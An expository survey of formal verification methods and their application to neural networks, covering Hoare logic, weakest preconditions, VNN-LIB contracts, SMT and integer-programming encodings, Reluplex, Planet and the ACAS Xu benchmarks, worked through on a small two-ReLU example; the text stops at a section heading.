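# Formal methods families in software engineering and their transfer to machine learning

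## What formal methods prove, and a neural network seen as a program

Formal methods are techniques that use logic and mathematics to prove that software meets a specification, a precise statement of what the software must do. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) recounts that Alan Turing proved in 1949 that a small factorial program always stops and gives the right answer. Turing split the program into single instructions, proved a lemma about each one and combined the lemmas. Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Peter Naur developed logics for programs in the late 1960s. Proving large programs correct by hand is impractical, so much of the work since then has gone into tools that find or check the proofs. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) reports that aircraft makers now use several such tools on avionics software.

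Testing can reveal errors but cannot show that none remain, as Møller and Schwartzbach (2024) note in *Static Program Analysis*. A test run covers one input, while a proof covers every input the specification allows, even when there are infinitely many.

### Specifications, soundness and false alarms

Most specifications have a precondition, which is what the proof may assume about the inputs, and a postcondition, which is what must then hold of the outputs. In a toy example from Albarghouthi, the precondition is x ≤ 0.1, the program computes r = x + 1, and the postcondition is r ≤ 1. The input x = 0.1 gives r = 1.1, so the property is false and 0.1 is a counterexample.

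A verifier is a tool that takes a program and a specification and tries to determine whether the program meets the specification. For neural networks, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes the verifier as a function that returns 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run. A verifier is sound if whatever it reports as proved is true of the object it analysed. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property in its scope and refutes every false one. A false alarm is a failure to prove a true property.

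*Formal Methods for Machine Learning Pipelines* (Urban, 2024) uses a shopping bill to explain false alarms. Four items cost €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35, for a total of €14.20. A shopper who rounds each price up to a whole euro gets €16. This method is sound because the rounded total is never too low, but a shopper with €15 would wrongly fear running short. Rounding up to the next half euro gives exactly €15, which removes the false alarm but makes the sums slightly harder.

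Whether an error makes a tool unsound or incomplete depends on what the tool is for, as Meyer shows in *Soundness and Completeness*. Suppose an analyser mistakes live code for dead code. If the analyser is a style checker, it has raised a false alarm and is incomplete. If it is part of a compiler that deletes dead code, it is unsound, because the compiler will delete code that the program needs. Meyer also points out that soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that rejects every program never approves a bad one. In practice "false alarms kill an analyzer", because programmers stop reading its warnings.

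A proof applies only to the object it analysed. Urban and Miné warn that many verifiers model neural networks using exact real numbers, while a network running on a computer rounds its results. A proof about the idealised network may therefore not hold for the one that runs.

### Rice's theorem and the five families

No tool can be sound, complete and fully automatic for all programs. This follows from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 proof that every non-trivial property of what programs do is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. It is undecidable if no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

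The proof uses the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. If a tool could tell whether any given program computes squares, it could also solve the halting problem. For any program A and input i, we can write a new program that first runs A on i and then returns the square of its own input. The new program computes squares exactly when A stops on i, so checking it with the tool would reveal whether A stops. Since the halting problem is undecidable, no such tool exists. The same construction works for any other non-trivial property.

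According to Urban and Miné, tool builders must therefore give up full automation and ask the user for help, give up generality and accept only some programs, or give up completeness and accept false alarms or runs that never end. They require every formal method to be sound. Meyer is a little more lenient and allows an early version of an analyser to be sound only for the language features it already handles, because developers build analysers step by step.

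Five families of methods have grown up under this constraint, and they differ in who does the work.

- In deductive verification, the user annotates the program with preconditions, postconditions and facts about its loops, and a solver proves the resulting formulas.
- In design by refinement, the user writes a chain of models that leads from an abstract specification to executable code, and a solver helps to prove each step.
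- With a proof assistant, the user guides the proof and a small trusted core of the tool checks it.
- In model checking, the tool explores every state of a model, but the user often has to build that model.
- In static analysis by abstract interpretation, the tool's designer decides in advance how to approximate programs, and the analysis then runs without help.

Deductive verification, refinement and proof assistants give up full automation, while abstract interpretation gives up completeness. Classic model checking gives up generality, since its soundness and completeness hold for the model, not the original system. Several of these families also use SMT solvers, programs that decide whether any values satisfy a logical formula about numbers or other data.

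### The machine learning pipeline

A machine learning pipeline has three stages. In data preparation, engineers collect, clean and convert the data. In training, an algorithm adjusts a model's numeric parameters until the model fits the data. In deployment, the trained model makes predictions on new inputs.

Each stage has different problems. Urban warns of "insidious silent bugs" in data preparation. A wrong conversion may change the data the model learns from without causing a crash. Training is highly non-deterministic, which Urban and Miné contrast with the predictability and traceability that developers of safety-critical software must show. The deployed model has only probabilistic guarantees, which hold relative to the training data.

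Data preparation scripts and training code are ordinary programs with loops, so Rice's theorem applies to them in full, whereas a trained model can be much simpler. In their 2021 review, Urban and Miné found that most formal methods for machine learning target trained models, especially neural networks, and that only a few address data preparation or training.

### A network as a program without loops

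A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. After this affine step, it applies an activation function, often ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with 0. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, which together map an input x to f(Ax + b). A feed-forward network applies one layer after another.

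Urban writes such a network as ordinary code without loops. Each affine step becomes an assignment, and each ReLU becomes a line that sets a variable to 0 if it is negative. A recurrent network's diagram contains a cycle, but the network repeats its step once per input item, so Albarghouthi can unroll it into a loop-free network when the input length is known.

Because of this structure, Rice's theorem does not apply to ReLU networks. A ReLU outputs 0 if its input z is at most 0, and outputs z if z is positive. Bollig translates the whole network into a formula of linear real arithmetic, a logic of sums, comparisons and quantifiers over real numbers. An algorithm can decide every formula of this logic, so a sound, complete and automatic verifier for ReLU networks is possible, at least for specifications that the logic can express. The verifier is not general, because it accepts only this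 kind of program.

Speed is the remaining obstacle. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, which for 300 ReLUs is about 10⁹⁰. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but no known algorithm always finds one quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repairs flaws in the original proof of this result and identifies the number of ReLUs as the source of the difficulty. The problem remains NP-complete even for networks whose weights and biases take only three different values.

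Exact verification is harder still for smooth activation functions such as tanh, because it involves constraints that no one has shown to be decidable without relying on contested hypotheses, as Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) explain in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. They also prove that a ReLU network at most four neurons wide can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, if its output is repeatedly fed back in as its next input. Deciding whether the values ever enter a given region is NP-complete if the limit on the number of steps is written in unary, with one mark per step. The problem belongs to a much harder class if the limit is written in binary, and it is undecidable if there is no limit. This matters for controllers, which apply the same network at every time step.

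A network is also an odd program because its code has no readable logic. Bollig shows two networks with the same structure of two inputs and three ReLUs. In one, all the weights are 1, 0 or −1, and a reader can work out that it computes the larger of its inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), so it seems to approximate the same function, but this isn't clear from the code.

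A network also usually has no written specification. An engineer can define a factorial mathematically, but nobody can do the same for which images show a dog, and Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Verification therefore checks partial properties, which a correct network should have but which are not enough to make it correct.

Finally, the inputs are numeric, and there are far too many possible inputs to test one by one. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, each a number between 0 and 1. Even with only two brightness levels per pixel, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images.

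### The running example

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to check by hand, and it serves as the running example for every method. The inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, and the program is:

```
a = x1 + x2
b = x1 - x2
p = max(0, a)
q = max(0, b)
y = p + q
```

Its first layer also appears in one of Urban's examples. The signs of a and b give four cases:

| a | b | y | Values of y |
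|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | at least 0 | 2·x1 | 0 to 2 |
| at least 0 | negative | x1 + x2 | 0 to just under 2 |
| negative | at least 0 | x1 − x2 | 0 to just under 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

The true range of y is therefore [0, 2]. Three claims about y make it possible to compare methods:

- y ≤ 3.5 is true, with 1.5 to spare.
- y ≤ 2.5 is true, with only 0.5 to spare, so a method has to be more precise to prove it.
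- y ≤ 1.5 is false. At (1, 0) both a and b equal 1, and y = 2.

Random testing would quickly show that y ≤ 1.5 is false, because about one random point in seven violates it. But no number of passed tests would prove y ≤ 2.5, which is true. A sound verifier never reports y ≤ 1.5 as proved. If it fails to prove y ≤ 2.5, that is a false alarm. A complete verifier proves or disproves each of the three claims.

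### Safety properties and local robustness

All three claims are input-output safety properties. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the general form: if x lies in a set D_in, then f(x) lies in a set D_out. In the running example, D_in is the square of allowed inputs, and D_out is the set of numbers up to 3.5, 2.5 or 1.5, depending on the claim.

The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, has properties of the same form. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a network that takes five measurements of an aircraft and an intruder and chooses one of five pieces of advice. One property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

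A model is locally robust at an example if it makes the same decision for every input within a given distance of that example. Local robustness is a safety property in which D_in is a small region around the example and D_out is the set of outputs that lead to the same decision.

The running example needs a decision before we can check its robustness, so let the answer be "high" if y ≥ 1 and "low" otherwise. At the point (0.7, 0), y is 1.4 and the answer is "high". Let the distance between two points be the larger of the changes in x1 and x2. Within distance 0.1 of this point, x1 lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and x2 between −0.1 and 0.1. Both a and b stay positive, so y = 2·x1, which lies between 1.2 and 1.6. The answer is therefore always "high", and the network is robust within that distance. It is not robust within distance 0.3, because the point (0.4, 0) gives y = 0.8 and the answer "low".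 The network is robust up to a distance of exactly 0.2, where x1 can fall to 0.5 and y to 1.

Cordeiro and colleagues use a version for numeric outputs, in which inputs within ε of the example must give outputs within δ of the original output. Around (0.7, 0), ε = 0.1 gives δ = 0.2. Neither version requires the original output to be correct, so a network that answers "high" to every input is robust at every point.

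The size of the region greatly affects how much work the proof takes. Within 0.1 of (0.7, 0), neither ReLU can switch between its two cases, so the proof needs only one row of the table. Over the whole square, a and b each range from −2 to 2, so both ReLUs are unstable, meaning that their inputs can be negative or positive, and the proof must cover all four rows.

Real networks have many more unstable ReLUs, but some are small enough for a verifier to decide whether a property holds. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) applies Marabou, a verifier built on SMT techniques, to two networks that classify anomalies. Each network has one layer of ten ReLU neurons, and so at most 1,024 combinations of active and inactive neurons. Marabou always reaches a proof or a counterexample on networks of this size.

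## Deductive verification with contracts and program logic

Deductive verification turns a program and its specification into logical formulas, and proving the formulas proves that the program meets its specification. Its logic goes back to articles by Floyd in 1967 and Hoare in 1969. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, counts both among the founding works of the field. Floyd attached assertions to the arrows of a flowchart and required every step to lead from one true assertion to the next. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, reasoned about program text instead, using axioms and rules of inference as in geometry.

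### Hoare triples and weakest preconditions

The basic statement of Hoare's logic is the triple {P} S {R}. It means that if the precondition P holds before program S runs, and S finishes, then the postcondition R holds afterwards. P and R form the contract of S.

The rule for assignments works backwards, replacing x with e in the postcondition to find what must hold before x = e. Albarghouthi's toy program computes r = x + 1 and should end with r ≤ 1. Replacing r gives x + 1 ≤ 1, or x ≤ 0, which the precondition x ≤ 0.1 does not guarantee.

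A proof about program S followed by program T needs an assertion M that holds between them. If {P} S {M} and {M} T {R} both hold, then so does {P} S; T {R}.

Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, showed how to calculate such assertions. The weakest precondition wp(S, R) is the least demanding condition under which S is certain to finish with R true. Three equations cover code without loops:

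- wp(x = e, R) is R with x replaced by e.
- wp(S; T, R) is wp(S, wp(T, R)).
- wp(if c then S else T, R) is "c implies wp(S, R), and not-c implies wp(T, R)".

The program meets its contract if P implies wp(S, R). This implication is the verification condition, and once wp(S, R) is computed, it contains no program statements.

### Loop invariants and the tools

Loops spoil the calculation, because nobody knows in advance how many steps to go back through. The user therefore supplies a loop invariant, an assertion that holds before and after every pass. Suppose a data preparation script clips n numbers to the range from 0 to 1, one per pass, and i counts the numbers it has processed. A suitable invariant is "the first i numbers lie between 0 and 1". It gives rise to three verification conditions:

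- The invariant holds at the start. Here i = 0, so there is nothing to check.
- Each pass preserves it. If the first i numbers are in range and the pass clips the next one, the first i + 1 are in range.
- The invariant gives the postcondition when the loop ends. Then i = n, so all the numbers are in range.

These conditions do not prove that the loop terminates. To prove that, the user also supplies a quantity that decreases with each iteration and cannot decrease forever, such as n − i.

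Several tools automate everything except writing the annotations. Dafny is a programming language with contracts and invariants in its syntax. Frama-C works on C programs, in which programmers write the contracts as special comments. Why3 has its own language, WhyML, and can send the same condition to many different provers. All three generate the conditions automatically and pass them mainly to SMT solvers. They also verify one function at a time, so when f calls g, the proof of f relies only on the contract of g, not its code. Finding the invariants is usually the hardest job left to the user.

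### The running example

For the claim y ≤ c, the calculation starts from the last line of the network and moves up. Before `y = p + q`, the condition is p + q ≤ c. The line `q = max(0, b)` is a conditional, so it splits the condition in two: if b ≥ 0 then p + b ≤ c, and if b < 0 then p ≤ c. The line `p = max(0, a)` splits each of these again. Replacing a with x1 + x2 and b with x1 − x2 then leaves four linear cases:

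| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| at least 0 | at least 0 | 2·x1 ≤ c |
| at least 0 | negative | x1 + x2 ≤ c |
| negative | at least 0 | x1 − x2 ≤ c |
| negative | negative | 0 ≤ c |

The precondition keeps x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, so none of the left-hand sides in the last column can exceed 2. This proves both y ≤ 3.5 and y ≤ 2.5 without a false alarm. For c = 1.5, the first case fails at the known counterexample (1, 0).

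The weakest precondition also gives the region where y ≤ 1.5 does hold. Since y is the largest of 0, a, b and a + b, the four cases reduce to x1 ≤ 0.75, x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5 and x1 − x2 ≤ 1.5. An engineer who could keep the inputs inside that region would have a correct contract.

The calculation needed no invariant, because a feed-forward network has no loops. This removes the main difficulty of deductive verification, but the number of cases can still reach 2ⁿ for n ReLUs. Tools can avoid writing out all the cases by naming each intermediate value and stating each ReLU once, as "either a ≥ 0 and p = a, or a < 0 and p = 0". The formula then grows only in proportion to the network, but the solver still has to handle the combinations of ReLU cases.

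### Languages for network contracts

Most verifiers read the network from an ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file and the contract from a file written in the VNN-LIB language. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) list the faults of the language's first version. It had no formal grammar, so solvers accepted incompatible variants. It also had no types and no defined meaning, and it could describe only one network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, users had to merge them into one file, so they verified something other than what they deployed. Cordeiro and colleagues add that the language was verbose, since local robustness for one image takes a line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

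In version 2.0, a query declares its networks before it constrains them. After a line giving the version, the claim y ≤ 2.5 looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

The last line negates the claim, because a query describes a counterexample. If the solver finds that no input satisfies all the assertions, it has proved y ≤ 2.5.

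A user who writes `real` in a query allows the solver to ignore rounding and accepts the risk. The query can instead name the number type the network uses, such as 32-bit floating point, and the solver must then account for that type's rounding.

A query can also declare several networks, or the same one twice. To state that raising x1 never lowers y, for example, a query declares a second copy of f, marks it as equal to the first and compares the two outputs. The solver can then reuse results about one copy for the other. Queries can also refer to values inside a network.

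ONNX still has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of what any model format must supply, such as its number types and the function that each model computes. They checked the consistency of the whole standard in the proof assistant Agda. The language has spread quickly. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that every benchmark in the regular track had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version. The tools could read most of the 2.0 files and fell back on version 1.0 when a file used features they did not support.

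VNN-LIB is a language for solvers, and two higher-level languages produce queries for those solvers. CAISAR builds on WhyML, so its users write contracts much as Why3 users do. A CAISAR specification can go to many verifiers, and it can refer to a whole dataset instead of spelling out each example. Vehicle is a functional language whose types include the sizes of inputs and outputs, so its compiler can catch size mismatches before verification begins. It turns a single specification into a loss function for training, queries for Marabou and code for proof assistants.

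Vehicle also addresses what Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap, the mismatch between the speeds, distances and switches that engineers reason about and the vectors of numbers that a network takes as input. If 0 stands for "no" and 1 for "yes", a verifier will usually also consider the values in between, including meaningless ones such as 0.97. In Vehicle, the user specifies how the engineers' quantities correspond to the network's vectors, and the compiler translates the contract.

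Cordeiro and colleagues argue that such problems belong to programming language design as much as to algorithms. They say a verification tool should offer five things: a rigorous semantics, support for the embedding gap, a link to the real implementation, proof certificates and a connection to training. When they wrote in early 2025, no tool offered all five. VNN-LIB 2.0 has since supplied much of the missing semantics.

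### Splitting a network into parts

Contracts can also break up a network that is too big to verify in one piece. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) cuts a network into consecutive parts and proves a contract for each. The guarantee about one part's outputs becomes the assumption about the next part's inputs. This is Hoare's rule for sequences, where the middle assertion describes the values that pass between two layers.

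Their tool, CoVeNN, finds these assertions itself, as a lower and an upper bound for each neuron at the cut. In their small example, an existing verifier first proves that two neurons lie within ±5 and ±10, but these bounds are too wide to prove the property. A search over actual inputs finds values only within ±2 and ±4, but these bounds probably do not hold for every input. CoVeNN then tries intermediate bounds of ±3 and ±5. The verifier cannot prove them, but in the attempt it proves ±4 and ±7, which are tight enough to prove the property.

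Duong and colleagues tested the tool on seven image networks and 140 robustness properties, with a graphics card of 24 GB and an hour for each property:

| Method | Properties proved |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN alone | 11 |
| NeuralSAT alone | 14 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, without refining the bounds | 45 |
| CoVeNN with α,β-CROWN | 59 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | 95 |

The largest network had 110 layers and about a million neurons. Neither existing verifier could prove any of its 20 properties when used alone, but CoVeNN proved 13 by splitting the network into three parts. Much of the gain comes from needing less memory, since the existing verifiers often ran out on the larger networks. The comparison may slightly understate α,β-CROWN's performance, because nobody tuned it for these networks and some of its optimisations did not support one of the layer types. CoVeNN returns only "proved" or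 "unknown", so it cannot show that a property is false.

Splitting a network can make true claims unprovable, as the running example shows. If the network is cut after a and b, the best possible bounds on each are −2 and 2. From these bounds alone, p and q could both be 2 and y could be 4, so even y ≤ 3.5 cannot be proved. The bounds omit the fact that a + b = 2·x1, which is never more than 2. Adding a + b ≤ 2 to the contract would make all the true claims provable again, but CoVeNN's contracts bound each neuron separately.

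### Controllers and the return of the invariant

A network that steers a car or an aircraft runs again and again, so the complete system does have a loop, and verifying it requires an invariant that accounts for the physics. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed proving separately that the network meets a contract and that the rest of the system is safe if the contract holds. The difficulty is finding a contract that is true of the network and strong enough for the second proof.

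*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) derives the contract from existing safety proofs. Differential dynamic logic extends program logic to programs that contain differential equations. Like a Hoare triple, the formula P → [α] R means that if P holds, then R holds after every run of the program α.

One example is a car following another. In each iteration of the program α, a controller chooses an acceleration, and the cars then move for up to T seconds according to the equations of motion. The proof uses a control envelope, a set of rules that specify which accelerations are allowed in which situations. For instance, full braking is always allowed. With a suitable loop invariant, an engineer can prove that any controller that stays within the envelope avoids a crash, however long the journey lasts.

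An existing method, ModelPlex, converts the envelope into a formula about the current state and the newly chosen acceleration. The network's contract then requires its choice to satisfy this formula in every state that satisfies the invariant. If a verifier proves this, the safety proof carries over to the car with the network in control, without anyone having to find an invariant that involves the network's weights.

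Such contracts contain products and powers, which most network verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues wrote a tool that divides the inputs into regions, replaces these nonlinear constraints with linear ones and passes the result to an ordinary verifier. It then checks any apparent counterexample against the original constraints, so the method stays sound and complete.

They applied it to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 270 ReLUs, which allow about 10⁸¹ on/off combinations in principle. They considered intruders in level flight, with a separate case for each of eight possible previous pieces of advice. In two cases, "do not climb" and "do not descend", the tool proved the networks safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe. Listing all the dangerous regions took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per case and produced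 up to 49,428 regions. In one unsafe example, the network first advises the pilot to climb and then to descend, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later.

The two positive results do not cover the advice "clear of conflict". They also do not hold for climbing or descending intruders, for which the tool found counterexamples in both cases.

Teuber and colleagues joined the network proof and the system proof by hand, a step that Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) automate with Vehicle in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. In their first case, a car drives in a crosswind with a position sensor that can be wrong by up to 0.25 units. The contract requires that, whenever the current sensor reading s and the previous reading t both lie within ±3.25, the network's steering correction differs from t − 2s by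 less than 1.25. Marabou can check that the network meets this contract. A proof by induction then shows that any controller meeting the contract keeps the car on the road forever, provided that the wind changes by at most 1 per time step.

The second case is a simulated device that doses an antibiotic. The contract requires that the drug already in the blood plus the peak from the new dose not exceed a safe level. Marabou proved that the network satisfies this contract, and a proof assistant derived that no sequence of doses causes an overdose. The proof uses a simple model of the body and assumes that each new dose comes after the previous one has peaked. It also relies on Vehicle's compiler to translate the contract correctly, since an error could mean that the two halves of the proof are about different properties.

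### Training and inference code

All of these contracts treat the network as a mathematical function. The code that trains and runs it is full of loops, so proofs about that code again need loop invariants. An ordinary matrix multiplication has three nested loops, and its floating-point result depends on the order of the additions.

Cordeiro and colleagues note that software verifiers could in principle check this code directly, but they found that these tools struggle with its size and complexity. Automated testing worked better, although it cannot prove anything. As a goal for future research, they propose a single language for writing both the pipeline and its specifications, including the correctness of the matrix operations and the convergence of training. The proofs about training that they cite, such as one that a single-layer perceptron converges, were written in proof assistants.

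## Constraint solving with SMT and integer programming

Deductive verification produces formulas that a solver must prove. Urban and Miné report that when avionics engineers verified C functions with Frama-C, an SMT solver proved 95% of these formulas without help. Bounded model checkers also translate every run of a program up to a fixed length into formulas for a solver to check.

Translating a feed-forward neural network into constraints for a solver takes fewer steps than translating a typical program. The network has no loops, so each line of its code can serve directly as a constraint, without any program logic.

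### A network as a formula

The formula consists of the input bounds, the affine equations, the ReLU constraints and the negation of the property. For the running example and the claim y ≤ 2.5, it is:

```
-1 <= x1 <= 1,   -1 <= x2 <= 1            (input bounds)
a = x1 + x2,   b = x1 - x2,   y = p + q   (affine equations)
p = max(0, a),   q = max(0, b)            (ReLU constraints)
y > 2.5                                   (negated property)
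```

As with a VNN-LIB query, any solution is a counterexample, and an unsatisfiable formula, one with no solution, proves the claim.

An SMT solver has two parts. A SAT solver assigns true or false to statements such as "a ≥ 0", and a theory solver checks whether the resulting numeric constraints can all hold together. Once every ReLU has a fixed case, the constraints are linear, and the theory solver can use the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. On the running example, the search could go like this:

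- Suppose a < 0. Then p = 0 and y = q. Since b is at most 2, so is y, which contradicts y > 2.5. The solver has ruled out two of the four cases without deciding the sign of b, and it records that any counterexample must have a ≥ 0.
- Suppose a ≥ 0 and b < 0. Then y = a, which is at most 2.
- Suppose a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0. Then y = 2·x1, which is at most 2.

No cases remain, so y ≤ 2.5 is true. The claim y ≤ 1.5 is false because the first case already has a solution at (0.7, −0.9), where a is −0.2, b is 1.6 and y is 1.6.

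### The same network as an integer program

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to integers. A variable that can only be 0 or 1 can represent the two cases of a ReLU. With d for the first ReLU and e for the second, and the same input bounds and affine equations as before, the program is:

```
maximise  y = p + q
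0 <= p <= 2d,   a <= p <= a + 2(1 - d)
0 <= q <= 2e,   b <= q <= b + 2(1 - e)
d and e are 0 or 1
```

If d = 0, the constraints force p to be 0 and a to be at most 0. If d = 1, they force p to equal a and a to be at least 0. The number 2 appears because a and b lie between −2 and 2. For a ReLU whose input lies between l and u, the constraints are 0 ≤ p ≤ u·d and a ≤ p ≤ a − l(1 − d).

A MILP solver usually begins by letting d and e take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Its maximum is 3, at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and d = e = 0.75, which proves y ≤ 3.5 but not y ≤ 2.5. The solver then fixes d and e to 0 or 1, case by case, and finds the true maximum of 2, which settles all three claims.

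### From three neurons to Planet

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) introduced what Urban and Miné call the first formal verification method for neural networks. The paper's network predicted the position of a robot's hand from its joint angles. It had three hidden neurons and was trained on 141 examples, according to the blog post *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016).

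Pulina and Tacchella replaced the neurons' smooth activation function with linear pieces before passing the network to a solver. If the solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the original network, they used smaller pieces and tried again. Making the approximation ten times more precise made the formula a hundred times larger, and their later experiments stopped at 20 hidden neurons.

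A ReLU consists of two linear pieces, so it needs no such approximation. Two solvers built for piecewise linear networks appeared in 2017. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced one of them, Planet. In Planet, a SAT solver chooses a piece for each ReLU, and a linear programming solver checks whether the choices so far are compatible. If they are not, Planet looks for a small group of conflicting choices and records it so that the search never tries that combination again.

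For each undecided ReLU, Planet uses a triangle that contains the graph of the function. Two sides come from the constraints p ≥ 0 and p ≥ a, and the third is the line joining the function's values at the ends of its input range. In the running example, the triangles give the same upper bound of 3 as the MILP with fractional d and e. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that this approximation is tighter than the one in Reluplex, the other 2017 solver.

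Ehlers compared Planet with two general solvers, Yices for SMT and Gurobi for MILP, on 500 queries about a network that predicts vehicle collisions. Both were too slow to be practical until Ehlers added Planet's triangle constraints to their input. Gurobi was then slightly faster than Planet on most queries, which suggests that the constraints mattered more than Planet's specialised search.

Planet took under two minutes to prove that a 1,341-node digit-recognition network would not classify a particular image of a 3 as a 4 when the image's inner pixels changed by up to 8%. With changes of up to 12%, Planet timed out after four hours.

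### Reluplex step by step

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) instead extends the simplex method itself. Simplex starts with values that may break some bounds and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex also lets values temporarily break the ReLU constraints. It stores each ReLU's input and output as a pair of variables and repairs the pair when the output does not equal the ReLU of the input.

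The running example shows how this works. The original simplex rules use "at least" rather than "more than", so suppose we look for an input with y ≥ 1.6, which would disprove y ≤ 1.5:

| Step | x1 | x2 | a | b | p | q | y | Next problem to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is too small |
| Raise y, and p with it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | p does not match a |
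| Raise a, and x1 with it | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | x1 is above 1 |
| Lower x1 and raise x2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | q does not match b |
| Raise q, and y with it | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 | None |

The search finds a counterexample at (1, 0.6) without splitting any ReLU into cases. Reluplex splits a ReLU only after repairing it several times (five in the experiments). Without this limit, the repairs might go on forever.

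### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues also gave the original proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They start from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. The problem is to decide whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where each clause combines three variables or their negations with "or", such as "x1 or not x2 or x3".

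Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can then evaluate a clause with terms q1, q2 and q3 by computing 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)), which is 1 if at least one term is 1 and 0 otherwise. For "not x", the network uses 1 − x. It adds up the results for all the clauses. The verifier has to decide whether this sum can equal the number of clauses, so a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

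The network's inputs are real numbers, however, so the construction must also rule out values such as ½. Katz and colleagues compute max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε and require the result to lie between 0 and ε. This doesn't exclude ½, because the result there is 0. One way to repair the proof is to compute max(0, x − ½) + max(0, ½ − x), the distance from x to ½, and require it to equal ½, which is true only when x is 0 or 1.

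The other half of the proof is that a counterexample can be checked quickly. This holds only if some counterexample can be written with a reasonable number of digits, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) supplied the missing bound on that number. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* shows that the problem is hard even for networks with just one layer.

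### The ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the system's advice in a table of over 2 GB, which raised concerns about whether certified avionics hardware had enough memory, so they replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

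The five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the lowest score determines the advisory. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers.

The first test was a set of eight simple queries, all with solutions, and a limit of four hours per query. The SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 solved none, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Ten harder properties followed, including these:

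| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| No "clear of conflict" for an intruder directly ahead (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| "Strong right" for a nearby intruder approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
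| No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Timed out | – |
| After "weak left", only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" when vertical separation is large | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The longest proof for a single network took 50 hours. The counterexample in the last row confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations. The plan was to fix this by retraining the network. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed. It monitors its rounding errors but can't guarantee that they never affect a result.

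These queries are much easier for current tools. Ladner and colleagues list 186 ACAS Xu queries in the 2026 competition, with a total time limit of six hours, or about two minutes per query.

### Neuron bounds and unstable ReLUs

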